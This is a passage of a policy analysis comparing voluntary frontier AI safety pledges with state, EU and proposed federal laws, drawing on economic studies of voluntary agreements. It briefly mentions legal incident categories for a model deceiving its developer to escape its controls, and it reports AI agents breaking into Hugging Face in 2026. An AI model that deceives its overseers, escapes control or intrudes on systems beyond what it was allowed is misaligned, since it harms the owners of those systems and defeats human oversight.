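| Reach abroad | Anyone supplying the EU market | Large foreign firms need a local representative | Many developers based there | Models developed or used in the state | Models developed or used in the state |
| Developers | Divided | Little open opposition | Most opposed SB 1047; Anthropic backed SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the final text | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |

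Technical capacity predicts almost nothing about which governments passed frontier AI laws. The UK has the best-funded testing institute and no frontier law, while Illinois has no testing body and the strictest audit rule. A lack of capacity might still explain why governments avoid laws that require officials to judge models themselves, since only the EU has clearly taken on that job. Even the EU made the political decision before it had the staff.

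The veto-player explanation works better for the American states, where one party could pass a bill without the other. But it can't explain why the EU passed the most demanding law through the most complicated process, or why the UK government didn't act despite its large majority. The governors of California and New York were also veto players, and although they belonged to the same party as their legislatures' majorities, both used that power to get weaker laws.

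The race argument shaped what the laws contain more than whether they passed. In the EU, California and New York, supporters got laws passed by dropping the provisions that industry feared most. Illinois is the exception, but by the time it acted, leading developers were asking for rules and two states had already passed similar ones. Illinois legislators could require an audit without much fear that companies would leave, because a developer can't escape the law by moving its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each of the three state laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

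The EU has few frontier developers but legislated anyway, which weakens the argument that governments rely on pledges because their laws can't easily reach companies abroad, at least for large markets. The desire to claim credit doesn't explain why governments choose pledges over laws either, since Newsom's office could call both SB 53 and the auditor laws the first of their kind in the nation.

Developers' support matches the outcomes better than most of these factors do. SB 1047 had the most powerful opponents and failed, while Illinois's SB 315 had leading companies behind it and passed easily. SB 315 is stronger than SB 53, which is evidence against the explanation that companies only support weak laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and reportedly supported SB 315 in 2026, though both bills included mandatory audits. However, SB 315 didn't include the power to block a release, which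 was probably the part of SB 1047 that worried developers most.

### How different these laws are from pledges

The state laws arguably just turn existing promises into statutes for the most part, so comparing them with pledges may exaggerate the difference. Twelve companies had already published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. In Illinois and California, developers can meet the duty to report on a new model through its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that leading developers usually publish anyway. Developers also still choose their own risk thresholds.

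SB 53 also lets developers weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a major change. This requirement is similar to a commitment in the Seoul text. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause.

The incident rules have a similar weakness. In all but one of SB 53's categories, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Illinois uses the same definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so it is unclear whether California law required a report.

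These laws change what happens when a company breaks its commitments. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. In Illinois, a company that departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and it can't avoid the duty by withdrawing its signature. Both states also prohibit materially false statements about following a framework, so a false claim about guarding model weights can be a violation even though consumer law would rarely cover it.

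The laws also give officials information that no pledge provides. Large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Safety employees can report dangers to the attorney general and are legally protected from retaliation.

Illinois's law differs most clearly from the White House accord in its audit rules. Under both, the company picks its auditor. But the accord lets the company decide what the auditor examines and share the findings only with its board, while Illinois specifies what the audit must cover, forbids financial ties with the auditor and requires publication. A federal law can replace parts of the Illinois scheme only if it includes equivalent audits.

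These provisions don't improve a poor framework. An auditor who finds that a company has followed a vague framework will report that it complied, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since only companies earning over $500 million have to publish a framework. The publicity and lawsuits that follow a violation may hurt a company more than the fine. Officials in the three states can do little more than hold a company to its own framework, and they cannot demand a better one. The EU goes further because the Commission can test a model itself, decide that the provider's safeguards are inadequate and order changes. If it uses those powers, the EU's law will differ greatly from a voluntary pledge.

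## Whether pledges lead to legislation or replace it

California can fine a developer for departing from its own safety framework, a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily. Supporters of pledges would say that this is how the process should work, with companies testing a practice under a pledge, officials learning whether it works, and a later law adopting it. The opposing claim is that a pledge makes a law less likely, because people who wanted the government to act conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem.

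A single pledge can give legislators better text to work from and still make them less likely to pass a law. So even if many promises have become law, pledges may have reduced the demand for legislation. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from other industries.

### From company policy to statute

Wildeford makes the fullest case that pledges lead to legislation. He argues that officials can easily get it wrong when they regulate a new technology in advance, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment, whose reviews have held up clean energy projects for years. A voluntary trial gives lawmakers evidence that a rule is workable. If companies don't widely follow the practice, or if it proves too weak, lawmakers can make it compulsory and add duties that companies hadn't volunteered for.

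Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and later became law in California. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, other companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to write their own, and SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. In the bill's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Other promises had mixed success.

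| Promise | Voluntary version | Binding version | How closely the law follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California, New York, Illinois | Closely; companies still set their own thresholds |
| Report on new models | White House, 2023 | The same three states; the EU | Closely, with penalties added |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | The same three states; the EU | The states require a company to describe its protections; the EU requires it to protect the model |
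| Red-team models | White House, 2023 | Biden's executive order, until January 2025 | Developers had to report the results |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Seoul, 2024 | No US state; the EU can restrict or recall a model | California's governor vetoed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and New York dropped one |
| Hire an outside auditor | White House accord, September 2026 | Illinois, July 2026 | The law came first and is stricter |

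Some of the wording in the pledges and laws is nearly identical. The 2023 White House text and SB 53 both refer to "unreleased model weights", for example. But no state law includes the strongest Seoul promise, to stop developing or releasing a model whose risks a company can't control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, similarly found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception, because few companies had promised outside reviews of their compliance before the state required yearly audits.

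It is less clear that companies' pledges to governments, rather than the companies' own policies, made these laws possible. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, already required a written safety protocol. Most of the governments that collected the most prominent pledges have not legislated. The US federal government and the UK still have no frontier AI law. South Korea passed one seven months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, but California, New York and Illinois built on promises that companies had made to other governments.

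In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, adopted many provisions of the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It changed the definition of a critical safety incident and the penalties, and added a three-year override of state laws on model development. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written (*Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock, 2026).

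Wildeford himself doubts that the gradual route is fast enough for AI, since aviation had decades to turn airlines' practices into rules. He also points out that regulators usually learn from failures, as when a dam collapse in Pennsylvania killed 78 people in 1911 and prompted the state's first dam safety law. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave nobody to write the law. California had a statute on frameworks in force a little over two years after Anthropic's first policy, which is quick for legislation but slow compared with the shift from chatbots to agents.

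### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill set out proposals from the Advanced AI Framework it published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The bill would make several voluntary practices compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would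 have 72 hours to report it. The June framework would have covered only developers of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The government could block a model's release or use only if it foresaw an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The disaster would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal body could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

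The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that these thresholds are high and resemble a clause in SB 53. California uses its thresholds to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government can act. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused damage on this scale. The test concerns the danger a model poses rather than the harm it has already done, so that record doesn't show how often a judge would find the test met.

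The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those rules make up most of the three state laws. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that statement, which is true only if the draft is not a strong federal law. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

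Anthropic would benefit from some of these provisions. American export controls forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and the draft would probably make it harder for officials to do that again without going to court. Requiring a judge's approval is also a reasonable protection against an administration that wants to punish a company it dislikes.

The draft is good evidence that pledges can lead to legislation, because a developer that once wrote its own safety policy now proposes to make such policies compulsory and to let the federal government block releases, a power no state has. But it also shows that a company can use legislation to prevent stricter rules. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, Illinois could lose its audit law, and states could not easily demand more in the areas the draft covers.

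### Experiments on public support for regulation

The most direct evidence for the claim that pledges replace legislation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used survey experiments to test whether modest voluntary programmes by companies weaken support for strict rules among voters, activists and government officials, who often demand environmental regulation.

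Malhotra (2019) describes the design in an article for Stanford's business school. Respondents first said how much they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers then described a voluntary programme and asked about the same regulations again. In the plastics example, companies promised containers with either 70% recycled content ("deep" self-regulation) or 30% ("shallow"), and either all or half of the companies in the industry took part.

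Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. In simulations, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% when every company joined a shallow programme and 4% when every company joined a deep one. Programmes that only half of the companies joined seem to have made little difference, so the number of participants mattered more than what they promised.

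If the same holds for AI, governments may weaken the case for a law by signing up as many companies as possible, which makes a pledge look successful. The Seoul commitments were broad but seem fairly shallow, since most of the resulting frameworks were vague. The 2026 accord had only six signatories, but they included most of the leading American developers.

This comparison has several limits. The experiments concerned plastic packaging and other environmental issues, and people may be less easily reassured about a technology they fear could escape human control. Respondents reacted to a description of a programme, not to years of news about whether companies had kept their word. Because they were asked the same question twice, they may also have inferred that the new information ought to change their answer. The simulated percentages show how shifts in opinion might add up, but they don't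 predict how a legislature would vote.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people respond when companies adopt contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. Announcing a change in corporate practice could raise public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement persuades people that the issue needs regulating.

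The two results may be compatible, because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that required the same practice. A pledge might therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that goes further. This is an inference from two sets of studies on other subjects, but it fits what happened in US states, where laws requiring frameworks passed and bans on risky releases did not.

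The companies' own interests could produce the same pattern without any change in public opinion. Once a developer has written a framework, a law that requires one adds little work for that developer, while rivals without one have to write their own. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some firms exceed legal requirements to trigger tougher rules that raise their rivals' costs. This motive could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, but it gives them no reason to support rules that would stop their own releases.

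The closest experiment on AI tested a different question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

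Respondents to Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government authority to self-regulation by only about 3. The preference for government was clear in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so many people who would choose a government regulator also found company self-regulation acceptable. Such broad but mild support for government regulation could weaken once a pledge is in place, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this.

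A cheap survey experiment could test whether pledges reduce public demand for regulation. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about the White House accord, then ask everyone whether Congress should require testing before release. Without such an experiment, the best evidence on AI is that demand for regulation remains high after three years of pledges. In a US survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI. But demand might have been higher without the pledges, and the incidents of 2026 probably raised it.

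### Why a government might accept a weak agreement

Even if pledges reduce the chance of a law, a government may be right to accept them. Economists have studied this choice in environmental policy since the 1990s. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models companies that join an agreement because they expect legislation otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) shows how an industry can use voluntary restraint to prevent a law. Consumers have to spend time and money to organise politically, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. This can benefit both sides, since both avoid a political fight.

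Earlier work often treated voluntary agreements as a cheaper and better alternative to clumsy regulation. But Lyon and Maxwell (2003), in *Self-regulation, taxation and public voluntary environmental agreements*, argued that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. In the agreements they studied, the government offers companies technical help and good publicity for reaching goals. The White House pledges had a similar structure, with a frontier safety law taking the place of the tax. *Resources* (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, likewise reported that most voluntary programmes dealt with pollutants that were still unregulated and for which legislative authority might be hard to get.

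The economist Matthieu Glachant added lobbying to the analysis. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the strictness of the threatened law and its chance of passing both depend on the political contest. A later version, *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004), assumes that the polluter lobbies Congress and that the agreement isn't legally binding. Both assumptions fit AI pledges well. Glachant concluded in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007) that governments should use such agreements selectively, depending on the industry and how much lobbying influences Congress.

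### When a pledge is worth having

Whether a government should accept a pledge depends on how much the pledge is worth and how much it reduces the chance of a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but has only a 20% chance of passing. Seeking the law alone is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that companies offer a pledge worth 3, but accepting it would cut the law's chance to 10%. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the pledge, as the 2023 White House text provided. The public gets 3 from the pledge plus a 10% chance of gaining 7 more from the law, for a total of 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.7. This is more than 2, so in this example the government should accept the pledge.

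A worse pledge might be worth only 1 and cut the law's chance of passing to 5%, perhaps because every company signs and the public loses interest. The total is then 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45, which is less than 2, so the government should refuse the pledge.

Suppose the law is worth L and the pledge is worth v, and the law's chance of passing is p without the pledge and q with it. Accepting the pledge is better when v + q(L − v) > pL, or v > L(p − q)/(1 − q). The pledge must therefore be worth more than about 1.1 in the first case above and 1.6 in the second. The table adds two cases with the same law.

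| Case | Chance of a law, without and with the pledge | Value of the pledge | Seeking the law alone | Accepting the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pledge, unlikely law | 20%, 10% | 3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Weak pledge, unlikely law | 20%, 5% | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Useful pledge, likely law | 80%, 40% | 3 | 8 | 5.8 |
| Worthless pledge that helps a law pass | 20%, 30% | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the pledge worth 3 always halves the law's chance of passing, it is worthwhile only if that chance would otherwise be below about 46%. If the bridge claim is right and the pledge makes a law more likely, even a pledge that has no effect by itself can be worthwhile.

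Pledges can also delay a law without preventing it. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Suppose a law worth 10 a year would arrive in three years, and a pledge worth 3 a year could start now. The pledge gains 9 before the law was due but loses 7 for each year it delays the law, so it is worthwhile only if the delay is less than about 15 months.

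A pledge's value should include only what companies wouldn't have done anyway. By that measure the 2023 White House commitments may have been worth little, since Wang and colleagues suspected that the top-scoring companies were already following them. But Congress was unlikely to pass a frontier AI law that year, so the government risked little by accepting them. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) thought they might be the strongest steps possible in the United States. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, so her judgement applies better to Congress than to the whole country. She added that courts might strike down a law forcing companies to share data with outsiders, as had happened to a Maryland law on online political advertisements, and that risk makes such a law worth less.

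Legislation was relatively likely in the UK in 2024, because Labour had the votes to pass a short testing bill. If AISI's voluntary access to models made ministers less willing to introduce one, that access may have done the public more harm than good. The access was still valuable, and ministers could have kept it while they legislated.

Governments can also get better pledges by making a law more likely. If a law would cost companies $100 million and has a 20% chance of passing, they should be willing to spend up to $20 million on a pledge that removes the threat. If the chance is 80%, they should be willing to spend up to $80 million. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites research finding that many voluntary climate agreements would work better if companies that missed their targets faced a real threat of other measures. The two White House agreements are consistent with this.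 Companies did not promise independent audits of their controls in 2023, when no frontier bill was close to passing. They promised them in September 2026, when Illinois had already required audits and senators were negotiating a federal law, though that summer's incidents could also explain the difference.

A strong threat of legislation doesn't make a pledge better than seeking the law, however. If $100 million of compliance buys safety worth 10, a $20 million pledge buys safety worth 2 at the same rate, which equals the expected value of seeking a law with a 20% chance of passing. A pledge that ends the threat comes out ahead only if companies can achieve more safety for the same money by choosing their own methods. That is plausible for research on new testing techniques, but less so for incident reports, which already cost little and which officials need most from the companies least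 willing to send them.
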